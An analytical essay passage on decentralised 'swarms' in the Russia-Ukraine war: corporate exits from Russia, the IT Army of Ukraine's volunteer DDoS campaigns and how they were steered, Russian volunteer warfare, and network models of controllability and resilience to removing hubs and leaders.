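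The same early conversation counts against Robb's later claim that the swarm turned a regional war into a new cold war and drove Russia toward China. On 25 February he already expected Russia and China to work together against American power. He noted that China had said it would not comply with an embargo, and Rutt compared the coming global division to the Cold War. Robb thought this would follow from a Russian victory and a Chinese move against Taiwan, neither of which happened as he expected. Still, he had predicted much the same outcome from the invasion alone, before the swarm had done anything. The swarm may have sharpened the break, but it is hard to argue that the swarm was necessary for it.

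### A swarm of elites

When Robb repeated his argument on The Jim Rutt Show in 2025, Rutt disagreed with most of it. He thought the response to the invasion had come from elites, especially the traditional internationalists in both American parties. He considered talk of a new cold war overstated because Russia's economy was only about as large as Spain's or Canada's, and its army had failed to defeat a much weaker opponent. He saw good reason to stop Putin from winning a war of territorial conquest. He did not find the nuclear threat credible because he thought using nuclear weapons would be insane.

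Robb partly conceded the point about elites. He blamed American neoconservatives for expanding NATO toward Russia's borders and putting the two countries on a course to conflict. He said the neoconservatives had started the response and the swarm then made it much bigger. This weakens his case further, because the swarm can have made less difference if the countries were already heading for conflict.

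Rutt also saw things differently in March 2022, when he told Burja that the West had mounted a partly intentional network response, in which companies gave up business at real cost without any legal duty to do so. Burja's explanation makes the two views easier to reconcile. He said Western organisations used to coordinate through private negotiations, but their staff now watch each other on Twitter. Journalists, public relations people and other professionals in France, Germany, Britain and the United States all read the same feed in English. They learn what their peers think and know that everybody else has seen it too, so a company can join a consensus within days.

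On this account the members of the swarm were themselves largely elites, so both men could be right about who took part. They disagree about whether anyone was in command. If a few politicians had organised the response, they could also have moderated it. But no politician could have reversed it with a phone call if thousands of managers, even well-connected ones, were each watching what the others did.

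The available figures cannot show why the companies left. More than half of the 1,000 companies had withdrawn services within about six weeks, which is consistent both with firms copying each other and with each reacting separately to the same shocking event. The order in which firms left would be better evidence. If they copied each other, a firm should have become more likely to leave soon after a direct competitor did. If customers forced them out, companies with famous consumer brands should have left sooner than little-known suppliers of industrial parts. Board minutes could show whether directors were discussing angry customers, payment problems or calls from ministers.

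### Leaving is not the same as selling

How completely companies seem to have left Russia depends greatly on how they are counted. The Yale researchers counted firms that had curtailed their operations beyond what the law required. Simon Evenett and Niccolò Pisani counted only firms that had divested, meaning they had given up a subsidiary in Russia. They gave their result in the title of their paper, *Less than Nine Percent of Western Firms Have Divested from Russia*.

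Both counts can be correct. If, out of 100 Western companies with Russian subsidiaries, 60 stop advertising, suspend sales or cancel new investment, and eight sell their factories, one researcher can report that 60 per cent have cut back and another that 8 per cent have divested. The Yale approach can also include a firm that served Russian customers from abroad and had no assets there to sell. Divestment is also slow, because an owner needs a buyer, so a count of divestments in the first year will miss some firms that intend to leave.

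The broader definition is more useful for Robb's argument about the first weeks, since a service that stops in March hurts its users immediately. But it treats large and trivial steps alike. Burja thought that only about half of the company measures he examined had any real force. Some software firms announced that they would take no new Russian clients but said nothing about their existing ones, who supplied most of their income. Russell reports that the companies on the Yale list represent about 40 per cent of Russia's gross domestic product, but this does not mean that Russia's output fell by nearly that much, because a company that only suspends new investment still employs people and pays taxes.

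The narrower count is better evidence of whether the break was permanent, because a company that has kept its factory can reopen it. Most companies apparently wanted to keep that option or could not find an acceptable way to leave.

### Did private acts change Russia's nuclear behaviour?

Even a complete corporate exit would not show that the swarm raised the risk of nuclear war. That would require evidence of a change in Russia's nuclear signalling, meaning the threats, alerts, exercises and deployments a government uses to remind opponents of its nuclear capability. The timing of the first major signal counts against Robb. Putin announced a special alert for Russia's nuclear forces on 27 February 2022, before most of the companies that later left had announced anything. He cited Western sanctions and aggressive statements by NATO officials.

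Later signals are harder to interpret because firms were leaving while governments tightened sanctions and sent weapons, and while Russian troops were doing worse than expected. To separate these causes, researchers would have to look for a period when many firms left but governments took no major new steps, and see whether Russia raised its alert level or moved warheads soon afterwards. Russian officials' public complaints about the boycott would be weak evidence, since governments choose such explanations for their effect. Records of what those officials told each other would be much stronger evidence. If nuclear threats instead increased with new weapons deliveries or battlefield defeats, long after the wave of corporate departures, that would suggest the boycott had little to do with the threats.

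Other analysts see considerable danger in the war even without a swarm. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Samuel Charap calls the potential for escalation quite high. He points to a full-scale conventional war in a country that borders four NATO members, the weapons the alliance sends to Ukraine, and Russian efforts to disrupt that supply.

Robb's own reasoning also points to the role of governments. When Rutt said in 2025 that Russia would never use its nuclear weapons, Robb replied that it depended on whether Russian leaders believed their country's existence was at stake, and said they saw Ukrainian membership of NATO as an existential threat. Only governments can admit a country to NATO. To link the swarm to nuclear escalation, Robb would need to show that it made governments more willing to admit Ukraine, or that Russian leaders considered the loss of foreign companies an existential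 threat in itself.

Rutt's position also has a weakness. It may well be irrational for Russia to start a nuclear war, but one could still start through accident or misjudgement. Robb pointed out that even if half of Russia's warheads failed, the rest would be more than enough. A small increase in the chance of nuclear war would be a serious drawback of the swarm, but nobody has yet shown whether the chance increased.

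### How private action can escalate a conflict

A swarm could escalate a conflict between states in at least three ways, although there is no proof that this happened in 2022. The target may blame a government for what private individuals did, public anger may leave leaders with fewer options, or private penalties may outlast the dispute and make it harder to settle.

One escalation risk is misattribution. In the spring of 2022, officials in Moscow saw American sanctions, public appeals by a Ukrainian minister and the departure of hundreds of Western firms within a few weeks, and could reasonably have suspected a single plan. Whether a state ordered the exit also matters in law. Russell compared the corporate exit with five criteria for a blockade, which is an act of war when a state imposes one. It met two of them, since there was already an armed conflict and the firms did not violate the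 rights of neutral states. It failed the other three because the firms were not states at war, could not enforce a general cut-off, and stopped only their own services, leaving everyone else free to exchange data with Russia. Russell therefore calls it a corporate boycott, but she thinks it might have been a blockade if a state at war had ordered the companies to act.

Moscow could not see whether anybody had given such an order, but the refusals by Meta, ICANN and Cloudflare were public evidence that Ukraine could not simply command technology firms. That evidence would not persuade a government determined to see a Western conspiracy, which may find the accusation useful whether or not it believes it. Robb also worried about a more immediate danger, that Russian air defence crews might mistake Moscow-bound drones for cruise missiles. That danger comes from the drones and would exist without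 any online mobilisation.

**Pressure on leaders.** In March 2022 Rutt suggested that there was a "maximum acceptable atrocity", a level of cruelty beyond which Western voters would force their governments to intervene. Nobody knew where it lay, so Putin could cross it by mistake. Rutt's precedent was Kosovo, where Western leaders first ruled out intervention, then changed their minds as reports of atrocities accumulated. Burja was sceptical because he thought public outrage makes intervention politically easier for governments that already want it, but does not push reluctant ones into war. Russia was also a far more dangerous opponent than the small Balkan states of the 1990s. Over the following months, Western governments sent Ukraine more weapons but did not send their armies to fight, which fits Burja's view better.

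Outrage may still influence smaller decisions and the advice that leaders hear. Robb says that people who questioned the campaign against Russia faced aggressive attacks online, and Hagens admitted that he had discussed the war less than he would have liked. If officials feel the same pressure, they may never propose negotiations. Public anger can also restrain Russia. Rutt introduced his idea as a reason Putin might avoid flattening Ukrainian cities. A platform that muted all outrage would weaken that deterrent as well as the pressure on Western leaders.

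Governments can offer to lift sanctions in return for a concession, but they cannot offer to bring back companies that left by choice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that sanctions do Russia 60 units of harm and private boycotts another 40, while the concessions needed for peace would do its government 80 units of harm. If Western leaders could lift everything, Russia would gain 100 and might accept. They can promise only the 60 that they control, so Russia is better off refusing. A government that expects the punishment to continue whatever it does also has less to lose by escalating.

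This problem would shrink if private penalties faded by themselves, as Robb first expected sanctions to do. The low rate of divestment suggests that many firms could return. But a penalty that fades regardless of what Russia does gives Western negotiators no leverage either. To be useful in bargaining, a penalty has to last while the offending conduct continues and end when it stops, and no one in a swarm can guarantee both.

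The participants may not agree on when to stop. Some companies and volunteers wanted Russian troops to leave Ukraine, while others wanted Putin gone. Burja suspected that the unspoken purpose of the government sanctions was to weaken Russia for years to come. In March 2022 Rutt proposed a compromise in which Russia would keep Crimea, the Donbas would have autonomy within Ukraine, and Ukraine would stay out of NATO for 15 or 20 years. The two governments could have signed such a deal, but it would not have obliged any company to reopen its shops. Burja expected a ceasefire that never becomes a peace treaty, which would leave firms with no clear date on which to announce that the reason for their boycott had ended.

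## How far a network can be steered: the IT Army of Ukraine

Fedorov could not make Meta or ICANN do what he asked, but he had more success with volunteers. On 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion, he announced an "IT army" and invited people with digital skills to join. Within about a month, its Telegram channel had more than 300,000 subscribers. The organisers then tried to get the volunteers to attack chosen targets at chosen times, and largely succeeded, mostly by leaving them fewer decisions to make.

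### An army with a misspelt address

The idea came from Yegor Aushev, a Ukrainian IT entrepreneur who pitched it to Fedorov in the first days of the war, according to the ETH Zurich report *The IT Army of Ukraine* (Soesanto, 2022). Ukrainian officials had discussed a volunteer cyber force for years, but had no proven plan and no military cyber command to run it. Fedorov asked for developers, designers, copywriters and marketers, and promised tasks for everyone. He also misspelt the channel's address, so the organisers had to redirect people to the right one. On the same day, somebody opened another channel under a different misspelling, and it had about 11,500 followers by June.

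The IT Army's first task listed 31 Russian banks, businesses and government websites and encouraged subscribers to attack them with DDoS or any other method, but it didn't include an attack program. The group's spokesman, an entrepreneur who calls himself Ted, recalled in The Record's *How Ukraine’s volunteer hackers have created a ‘coordinated machine’ around low-level attacks* that at first nobody really knew how the IT Army was supposed to work. Volunteers downloaded whatever tools they could find and clicked on malicious links that strangers had posted in the group's chat. Soesanto (2023), in *Ukraine’s Counter-Hybrid Campaigns in Cyberspace*, thought this could have ended the IT Army in its early days. The organisers responded with a list of recommended tools and simple instructions, and in April they opened a website for both.

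### Copying in both directions

The IT Army was only ever part of the network. WGCU News (2023) quotes an estimate of more than 30 separate volunteer groups, and many of them ran their own Telegram channels. Soesanto joined hundreds of channels and chats and traced how particular targets moved between them.

Some targets spread as the organisers intended. At 3.50 p.m. on 18 March 2022 they posted the address of a Chechen government newspaper, and six other channels and chats repeated it within about four hours, some without crediting the source. Other targets spread less readily. On 14 March the organisers had posted the website of Asna, a network of more than 10,000 Russian pharmacies, but only two other groups passed it on. The target spread widely on 22 March, after a students' channel had found two more of the company's internet addresses and called for an attack that morning. A channel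 with about 69,800 subscribers then assigned two of its teams, each with about 1,000 members, to the pharmacies.

Members also acted before the organisers did. From the end of February they argued about whether to attack QIWI, a Russian payment company. One objected that people needed at least one way to send money from Russia to Ukraine, while others said they were already attacking it on their own. The channel with 69,800 subscribers joined in on 4 March. The IT Army did not name QIWI as a target until 29 March, when it suddenly declared the attack urgent.

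In early April a member suggested three times that the IT Army attack EGAIS, the system Russia uses to track and tax alcohol. The organisers adopted the idea on 2 May and credited a subscriber. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that producers and distributors could not ship alcohol for the early May holidays because the system had failed.

These cases show that in the first months the IT Army's list worked like a popular example in Robb's bazaar. Other groups could copy it, improve on it or ignore it, and the IT Army's organisers could copy them in return. Fedorov's endorsement gave the IT Army a huge audience but no authority over neighbouring groups. Because the cases are selected, they do not show how often other groups followed the list.

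### From target lists to borrowed computers

Russian companies could also read the published target lists, and they used them to make quick repairs that weakened the attacks. On 2 October 2022 the organisers stopped announcing targets in advance. From then on, the volunteers' attack programs fetched the current targets from a central source, and the channel reported the results afterwards. These reports were incomplete, and in July 2023 the channel mentioned only five campaigns.

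Other changes had prepared for this. The IT Army endorsed four attack programs, all written by Ukrainian developers who worked closely with it. In July 2022 the developers of one program noticed that hostile users were adopting their code, so they stopped publishing it and restricted the program to the IT Army's purposes. Volunteers could also rent servers from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft and send the login details to an automated Telegram account. The organisers then installed the attack programs on those servers and synchronised the attacks, so a volunteer could take part without choosing a target, running a program or knowing who was under attack.

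A smaller in-house team carried out more difficult operations. The open part of the IT Army required no registration, but applicants to this team had to describe their experience, say whether they had served in the military or an intelligence agency, and pass tests of skill and loyalty. More than 200 people applied within two weeks in March 2023. Soesanto cites a Dutch member, known online as Hactic, who told the newspaper de Volkskrant that 25 to 30 "generals" from the Ukrainian secret service and government managed the IT Army. They picked the "colonels", including Hactic, who took part in offensive operations.

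Other accounts disagree about who is in charge. *The IT Army of Ukraine*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, refers to a likely takeover of the in-house side by the intelligence service and the defence ministry. Ted said each unit has someone in charge but the group has no single leader. The Australian Army Research Centre's paper, also titled *The IT Army of Ukraine*, reports that the digital ministry now gives only non-operational support and that members lead the group entirely. These accounts could all be partly right, since they cover different years and different parts of the organisation. But the only evidence for Hactic's hierarchy is one man's word, and Ted has reasons to play down any connection with the state.

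### How many people took part

Nobody knows how many people took part in the attacks, and Soesanto doubts that even the organisers know. The figures in his two reports measure different things.

| Date | Measure | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Late March 2022 | Channel subscribers, at the peak | 307,186 |
| May 2022 | Regular participants from abroad, according to Russia | over 65,000 |
| 10 June 2022 | Channel subscribers | 259,225 |
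| June 2022 | Members of the official chat | about 3,200 |
| July 2023 | Channel subscribers | 172,810 |

A subscriber may be a volunteer, a curious bystander or a Russian who wants warning of attacks. CSIS repeats an estimate of 65,000 participants, but the figure seems to come from the Russian foreign ministry, which had an interest in making foreign involvement look large. The Australian Army Research Centre still credits the IT Army with 300,000 to 400,000 people, which matches only the peak number of subscribers.

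The IT Army's channel lost about 44 per cent of its subscribers between March 2022 and July 2023. Small Wars Journal's *Ukraine’s IT Army is Waging a Crowdsourced Cyber War Against Russia* (2025) reports that casual supporters have since drifted away and the most dedicated have stayed. According to the security company Radware, the top contributors ran nearly 350 machines that attacked continuously. The number of people was therefore a poor measure of the IT Army's strength by 2025.

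### Claimed and confirmed effects

The digital ministry said in February 2023 that the IT Army had attacked about 2,240 targets in a year. By 2025 the group estimated that it had done well over a billion dollars of damage to the Russian economy, and it claimed to have carried out the largest DDoS attack in history in June 2024. Outside counts are much lower. The CyberPeace Institute, a Swiss organisation, detected at least 92 attacks in two years, while the IT Army claimed to have affected more than 400 companies in one year. A single attack can affect many companies, so both numbers could be right, but neither measures the damage.

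The evidence is better for a few attacks. *The Dynamics of the Ukrainian IT Army's Campaign in Russia* (Fendorf, 2023) reports that the group delayed Vladimir Putin's speech at an economic forum in St Petersburg by more than an hour. RuTube, a Russian video platform, took nearly three days to restore service after an attack in May 2022, according to UA.News' *From NotPetya to Aeroflot* (2026). The president of Gazprombank, a large Russian bank, publicly admired an attack that took down the bank's website, text message service and call centre at the same time.

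The in-house team carried out the operations against RuTube and Gazprombank, so they are weak evidence of what the open network can do. The attack on the alcohol system is better evidence, because a member proposed it and volunteers kept it going for days. The in-house team's most serious claim, that it blacked out parts of the region around St Petersburg in October 2022, remains doubtful. CSIS repeats it as a reported success, but Fendorf could not establish whether the attack had happened.

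Most of the IT Army's attacks are simpler. More than 90 per cent of those that Fendorf found in its messages were DDoS attacks, which seldom cause long disruptions. Serhii Prokopenko, a Ukrainian cybersecurity official, told The Record that the volunteers had forced Russia to divert resources from attacking Ukraine to defending itself. His claim is plausible, but he gave no figures.

The later attacks were more closely tied to the fighting. Small Wars Journal reports that the IT Army worked with Ukrainian intelligence to disrupt Russian security cameras during drone strikes on oil refineries. The volunteers of March 2022 could hardly have disabled the cameras at the right moment, because they took anywhere from minutes to days to start attacking a target.

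Ukraine's wider cyber effort is less orderly than this suggests. In July 2024 another group, the Cyber Corps, appeared on Telegram and claimed that Ukrainian military intelligence officers had created it. *The Cyber Corps* (Soesanto, 2026) links the group's story to a split inside the IT Army. In October 2025 Ukraine's parliament approved a bill to create a Cyber Force, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Ukraine’s Future Cyber and Space Forces*. But in a June 2026 interview with LB.ua, *Експерт з кібербезпеки Єгор Аушев*, the cybersecurity expert Yehor Aushev complained that the country still lacked clear coordination of its offensive cyber operations.

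### The levers and their limits

The organisers steered their volunteers by choosing targets, supplying and automating tools, giving recognition and withholding information. Each method governed a different part of what a volunteer did.

The organisers' choice of targets had the greatest effect on volunteers who wanted to help but had no ideas of their own. It also let the organisers time attacks to do the most harm: tax websites at the end of the filing season, businesses on weekdays, and cinemas and food delivery at weekends. But published targets were only suggestions. The students' channel launched its attack on the pharmacies eight days late, and some members attacked QIWI without waiting for anyone.

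Supplying volunteers with an attack program controls how they attack. Most volunteers cannot hack into a bank, but they can install a program that floods its website, so these programs brought in unskilled people and steered them toward DDoS. The same program works against targets that the supplier would never choose. The developers who closed their code in July 2022 made this harder, but they could not recall copies that others already had.

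In March 2022 a volunteer who lost interest stopped attacking. A year later, because the attacks were automated, a volunteer who had installed the program and forgotten about it might go on attacking for months. In Granovetter's terms, the organisers now had to reach each person's threshold only once, when the person installed the program, rather than for every new target. Members could no longer take part in one attack and sit out the next, though they could still leave by removing the program or cancelling a rented server.

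Public recognition has more effect on volunteers' effort than on their choice of targets. Every week the IT Army published the names of the 15 users who had generated the most attack traffic. The list rewarded users for sending more traffic to the assigned targets, but it could not stop them from attacking others as well. Soesanto found that it had done little to slow the loss of volunteers, who left mainly because the tasks were repetitive. The pro-Russian group NoName057(16) also pays its participants, according to Diena.lt's *Prorusiškų programišių grupuotė kibernetines atakas Europoje pavertė „patriotiniu žaidimu“*.

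Keeping the target list secret kept Russian companies from preparing, and it also kept members from objecting. The volunteer who argued for leaving QIWI alone could not have done so if he had not known it was a target. But secrecy also had a disadvantage for the organisers, because other groups could no longer copy the list. Until October 2022 the organisers had loose influence over a large part of the wider network. Afterwards they had tight control over the machines that ran their programs, but probably much less influence over everyone else.

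### Attacks on civilian services

Fendorf sorted the IT Army's messages up to June 2023 by economic sector. Financial firms appeared in 93 messages, information technology in 57 and government bodies in 55. Retailers and other traders appeared in 42, as did media and entertainment. Military and intelligence networks appeared in only two, perhaps because Ukrainian spies preferred to keep them running so they could listen in.

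Ordinary Russians therefore bore much of the disruption. In June 2022 the IT Army attacked the system through which students apply to Russian universities. In March 2024 it hit the payment system for Troika transport cards, and passengers in Moscow and Kazan could not pay for tickets or top up their cards. These attacks followed the group's policy and were not the excesses of unruly volunteers. Its mission statement declares that every resident should "feel and tire from their state's aggression".

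The IT Army's organisers published the calls to attack, but nobody outside the group knows which of them made the decisions. Ted says an intelligence team picks the targets. Members and outside groups also contributed to the choice of targets, as with the alcohol system and the pharmacies, but from October 2022 every target of the automated attacks had to be on the central list.

Whoever controlled the target list could also have restrained the network by leaving targets off it, and some evidence suggests that they did. Fendorf found no attacks on health care and only one on education. But he used the United States Census Bureau's classification, which counts pharmacies as shops, so the attack on Asna's online pharmacy does not appear under health care. He also found that the IT Army had avoided attacking Russia's railways, apart from one data leak, and suggested that the rail network might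 be too useful for spying to disrupt. In July 2023, a month after his article appeared, the IT Army claimed a DDoS attack on the railways. The group has since promised to spare medical and humanitarian facilities, in line with the Red Cross's rules for civilian hackers.

### When the network steers the state

In Russia, volunteers have put pressure on the government. Private individuals and improvised groups fight alongside the regular army with cheap technology and little central coordination. Mariya Omelicheva, a professor at the US National Defense University, calls this "DIY warfare" in a January 2026 memo for PONARS Eurasia, an academic network.

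Her opening example is a drone strike on a Ukrainian position in Chasiv Yar. A start-up had built the targeting system, volunteers in Tula had made the drone, and donors on Telegram had paid for it. A civilian with little flying experience steered it for Española, a volunteer formation that recruits football hooligans. The state news agency RIA Novosti released a video of the strike in April 2025, but within hours pro-war military bloggers had pressured the agency into taking it down.

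Governments usually steer such groups through funding, which is much harder when the groups raise their own money. One Russian organisation reported collecting $1.7 million for militias, special forces and marines in the first weeks of the war, and a Telegram channel collected 30 million roubles (about $374,000) for drones in August and September 2024. Española's leader boasted on state television that his unit received nothing from the state or from oligarchs. If that was true, the defence ministry could not discipline the unit by cutting its budget.

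The bloggers may also have influenced the Russian army's leadership. In late 2022 they criticised Colonel Sukhrab Akhmedov for sending poorly supported troops into costly assaults, but the military promoted him. He later assembled soldiers for a speech in an area the Ukrainians were watching, and a rocket strike killed or wounded hundreds. The bloggers criticised him again, and the defence minister dismissed him in November 2024. General Dmitri Bulgakov, who was in charge of supplies, lost his post in September 2022 after similar criticism.

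Omelicheva sees these and other dismissals as a pattern. Their timing is consistent with the bloggers having influence, but the failures that angered the bloggers also gave the ministry its own reasons to act. In Akhmedov's case, the ministry resisted the bloggers for about two years. The removal of the video is stronger evidence of their influence, because it happened within hours and the agency had no obvious military reason to delete something it had just released. The new defence minister, Andrei Belousov, also met leading bloggers soon after his appointment, so he evidently thought they mattered.

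The Ukrainian member who proposed the alcohol system influenced an organisation that could have rejected the idea. The Russian bloggers were harder for officials to refuse because they made it more politically damaging to ignore them. But even they could only press for a general's removal, not appoint his successor, and nobody in this network could restrain the rest of it. Omelicheva cites Human Rights Watch's findings that volunteer drone operators around Kherson have hunted and killed civilians.

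### A formula for control

Liu, Slotine and Barabási's *Controllability of complex networks* (2011) offers a more exact way to ask how many members someone would have to influence. It models a network as nodes joined by arrows. Each node has a state, a number such as the amount of attack traffic a volunteer sends. The state's rate of change depends on the sum of the states of the nodes pointing to it, each multiplied by a fixed weight. The network is controllable if outside signals can move all the nodes from any starting values to any chosen final values. A driver node is one that needs its own outside signal.

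For nearly all choices of the weights, the smallest number of driver nodes is

N_D = max(1, N − M),

where N is the number of nodes and M is the size of the maximum matching. This is the largest set of arrows in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node.

In a chain of five people, Anna influences Boris, Boris influences Clara, Clara influences David and David influences Elena. No two of the four arrows share a start or share an end, so M = 4 and N_D = 5 − 4 = 1. This means a signal to Anna is enough to control the whole chain.

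If Anna instead influences each of the other four directly, all four arrows start with her, so a matching can contain only one of them. This gives M = 1 and N_D = 5 − 1 = 4. Boris and Clara receive the same message from Anna, so when she pushes one of them to attack harder, she pushes the other too. To raise Boris's traffic while lowering Clara's, somebody has to contact at least one of them separately.

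A Telegram channel with 300,000 subscribers who listened only to it would be a hub of the second kind and would need 300,000 drivers. By this measure the IT Army was almost as hard to control as a network can be, because the formula counts the drivers needed for complete control over every node, including the ability to make each volunteer do something different. Steering a swarm requires far less control. The IT Army's organisers wanted everyone to attack the same bank at the same time, and a hub is ideal for that.

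Cowan and colleagues (2012) made the more fundamental objection that the high counts depend on assuming a node's state stays the same unless something else changes it. Most real things also change on their own, as when a volunteer's enthusiasm fades. The model represents this with an arrow from every node to itself. The five self-arrows then form a matching of size 5, so N − M = 0 and N_D = max(1, 0) = 1 for the hub as well as the chain.

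One signal can be enough because people who forget at different speeds respond differently to the same series of messages. If Boris loses interest within a day and Clara within a month, Anna can time her calls to leave Clara active and Boris idle. In larger networks, the single signal may have to enter at several points. A reasonable change in the assumptions has reduced the number of signals needed for the same five people from four to one, so that number alone is weak evidence of how governable a real network is.

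Both versions also assume that the effect of a signal is proportional to its strength, so a strong enough one will move anybody. But a volunteer with a high threshold may ignore ten appeals and act on the eleventh, and one who thinks it wrong to attack a pharmacy may leave the group when the appeals become stronger. The weights on the model's arrows cannot represent such a refusal. A computer that fetches its targets from a central list behaves much more like the model, so the organisers made their network more controllable by relying less on volunteers' decisions and more on their computers.

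### What steering cost

Most of the channel's early losses came before the organisers tightened control, so tighter control does not explain them. The channel had lost about 48,000 subscribers by June 2022, four months before the organisers hid the target list. From then until July 2023 it lost about 6,500 a month, roughly a third of the earlier rate. Soesanto suggested that members left because the novelty had worn off, the work was dull, and the attacks had no visible effect on the battlefield.

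Central control may still have made the work duller. The Internet Forces of Ukraine, a sister organisation for online propaganda, gave its followers prepared texts and lists of accounts on which to post them, and took no suggestions. Its channel lost 61 per cent of its subscribers in about 16 months, compared with the IT Army's 44 per cent. This is only weak evidence, because the Internet Forces also gave instructions almost entirely in Ukrainian and so reached fewer people. The IT Army could replace departing members with rented servers, but it lost any ideas they might have contributed.

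The loss of openness is easier to date. Before October 2022, a student could improve a target and a member could argue against one in public. Afterwards, volunteers received selected reports of what their computers had done. Outsiders also lost the public record. Fendorf had to count messages by sector, partly because the organisers no longer publicly named the individual sites they were attacking.

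Steering also made it harder for Ukraine to deny responsibility. In April 2022 the digital ministry promised to report the IT Army's victories every Monday, and in October the IT Army published data on Russian taxpayers that it said it had obtained with Ukraine's special operations forces. The ministry later told The Record that the group was a separate volunteer community on which it did not comment, and Prokopenko said that officials did not give it tasks. *All Quiet on the Cyber Front?*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, notes that Ukrainian officials often deny any coordination but have at least encouraged the volunteers.

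A single target list made the attacks easier to link to the Ukrainian government. When volunteers chose their own targets, a strike on a pharmacy might have been the work of a few students. Once thousands of machines drew on the same list, somebody must have added each target to it. That person may not have worked for the government, but a minister had called up the army and his ministry had celebrated its results, so Russia had good grounds to suspect the government. The list gave Ukraine no control over neighbouring groups, so Russia might also blame Ukraine for attacks on targets that were never listed.

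## Why there is no single off switch

The IT Army's organisers gained control by putting their targets on one central list, but that list also gave Russia something to attack. If Russian hackers had disabled it, thousands of machines would have stopped receiving targets. But the volunteers would still have had their computers, chat groups and reasons for joining, and somebody could have set up another list.

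Governments and companies that try to stop a network can capture or kill its leaders, remove its community from a platform, seize its servers or block its software. Each can do real damage, but it usually leaves the members with enough to start again.

### When a network falls apart

In *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000) derived the share of members that would have to disappear from a randomly linked network before the rest could no longer reach each other.

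Suppose a message reaches Boris over one of his links. To pass it on, he needs another link to someone who is still there. People with many links are more likely to receive the message, so the average recipient has more links than the average member. This larger average is κ, the mean squared number of links divided by the mean number. One link brought the message, which leaves κ − 1 for passing it on. If the police remove a share f of the members at random, only (1 − f)(κ − 1) of those links still lead to anyone. The network holds together while this number is above 1, so it breaks apart at

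f = 1 − 1/(κ − 1).

A forwarded message dies out for the same reason, when each recipient creates fewer than one new recipient.

In a random network whose members average four links, κ is 5 and the formula gives 1 − 1/4, or 75 per cent. At that point, each recipient has on average four links for passing the message on, but three of them lead to people who have been removed. Police who arrested members at random would have to remove three-quarters of them to break up the network, and small groups would still survive.

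Hubs, the few members with very many links, raise the breaking point considerably. In an invented network of a million people, 990,000 have two links each and 10,000 hubs have 202 each. The average is still four, but κ is now 103 and the breaking point is about 99 per cent. Random arrests mostly catch people with two links, and enough hubs remain to keep the others in touch.

Police can do far better if they know who the hubs are. The hubs have about half of all connections, so arresting those 10,000 people removes about half of everyone else's links. Somebody who receives a message then has one other link to pass it along, and there is only an even chance that this link still reaches anyone. The message soon stops spreading, although 99 per cent of the members are still free.

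Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, showed this contrast in simulated networks of 10,000 nodes. In a network with large hubs, removing 5 per cent of the nodes at random did not change the average distance between the rest. Removing the 5 per cent with the most links doubled it. In a network without hubs, it made little difference which nodes they removed. The textbook *Network Science* gives estimates for real networks.

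| Network | Breaks apart after random losses of | Breaks apart if the best-connected go first, after losses of |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 92% | 4% |
| Mobile phone calls | 78% | 20% |
| Scientific collaboration | 92% | 27% |
| Film actors | 98% | 55% |

Cohen, Erez and colleagues found in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* that targeted removal also damages a network before the breaking point. The email figures seem to show that finding and removing the right 4 per cent would work almost like an off switch.

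### Why the model is too optimistic

Removing a hub keeps the other members apart only if they form no new links afterwards. If Anna is the only connection between Boris, Clara, David and Elena, her arrest isolates all four. But if Boris remembers Clara's username and she remembers David's, the three can be back in touch that evening. *Network Science* shows that a network built around one hub can survive losing it if the outer members also link to each other. In the book's small example, this doubles the number of links, which would be expensive for an airline or a power company but nearly free for an online group.

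Speed therefore matters as much as the choice of targets. *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability*, an analysis of criminal intelligence from the Brazilian Federal Police, notes that the fixed model is valid only if the police finish their attacks before the network has time to recover. If they need to remove 40 hubs and can arrest ten a month, they will never succeed against a network that replaces ten a month.

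The police also need to know whom to remove. *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation* notes that no method can find the smallest set of members whose removal would break up a large network, even with a complete map, which police rarely have.

*The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks* (Duxbury and Haynie, 2020) simulates how members of a network respond to attacks, using data on 16,847 drug deals between 7,295 users of an online market. It compares removing central users with removing many weakly connected users and with flooding the market with misleading signals. Removing central users worked when the attack was large. When the attack could affect only a small part of the market, both alternatives deterred more deals. Misleading signals may work better in a drug market, where a buyer has to decide whether to trust a stranger with money,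 than against volunteers who flood a bank's website, because the volunteers do not have to trust anybody.

More fundamentally, an open-source network can spread methods without any links between its members, as the insurgents in Iraq did. Arresting everyone who had ever spoken to the inventor of a bomb would not have stopped a stranger from reading about it in the news. The model measures whether members can reach each other, but members who see the same target can swarm it without being in contact.

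### Removing leaders

To remove a leader, a government needs to know who the leader is and be able to reach them. Studies disagree about what happens after a removal, partly because they make different comparisons.

Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) covers 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 in which a group lost a leader. She found that these groups were less likely to collapse than groups whose leaders had been left alone, and that large, old and religious groups were particularly hard to destroy. But governments are likely to put most effort into hunting the leaders of their most durable enemies, so those groups might have outlived the others anyway.

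Bryan Price reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012). He measured how long 207 terrorist groups lasted between 1970 and 2008, so his results also count groups that declined slowly after losing a leader. Groups that lost a leader ended sooner, and the effect was greatest among new groups. A group that lost its leader in its first year was more than eight times as likely to end as one that did not. The effect weakened as groups got older and was gone after about 20 years.

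Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?*, also from 2012, has the most convincing design. It compares the successes and failures among 118 attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders, drawn from a sample of 90 campaigns. Governments choose whom to target, but whether an attempt succeeds depends partly on luck, so the insurgencies that lost a leader should otherwise be fairly similar to those where the attempt failed. When attempts succeeded, governments were more likely to defeat the insurgency, and insurgent attacks tended to decrease.

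Removing leaders can therefore work, at least against organisations that depend on them. All three studies examine groups with an identifiable leader, so they are weak evidence about open-source networks. The insurgency in Iraq had dozens of such groups. In 2006 American forces killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led al-Qaeda's branch there, but the branch found a new leader and later became Islamic State. Robb said on The Jim Rutt Show that the Iraqi groups were so thin that American forces could dismantle any one of them very quickly. The insurgency continued because the groups did not depend on one another.

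An attack on a leader can even bring supporters together. In March 2015 an air strike apparently wounded Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Johnson, Leahy and colleagues (2019) report in *Hidden resilience and adaptive dynamics of the global online hate ecology* that two clusters of online supporters merged within days. They noticed rumours in those clusters about who would succeed him, which makes a link between the strike and the merger plausible, but a single merger could also be a coincidence.

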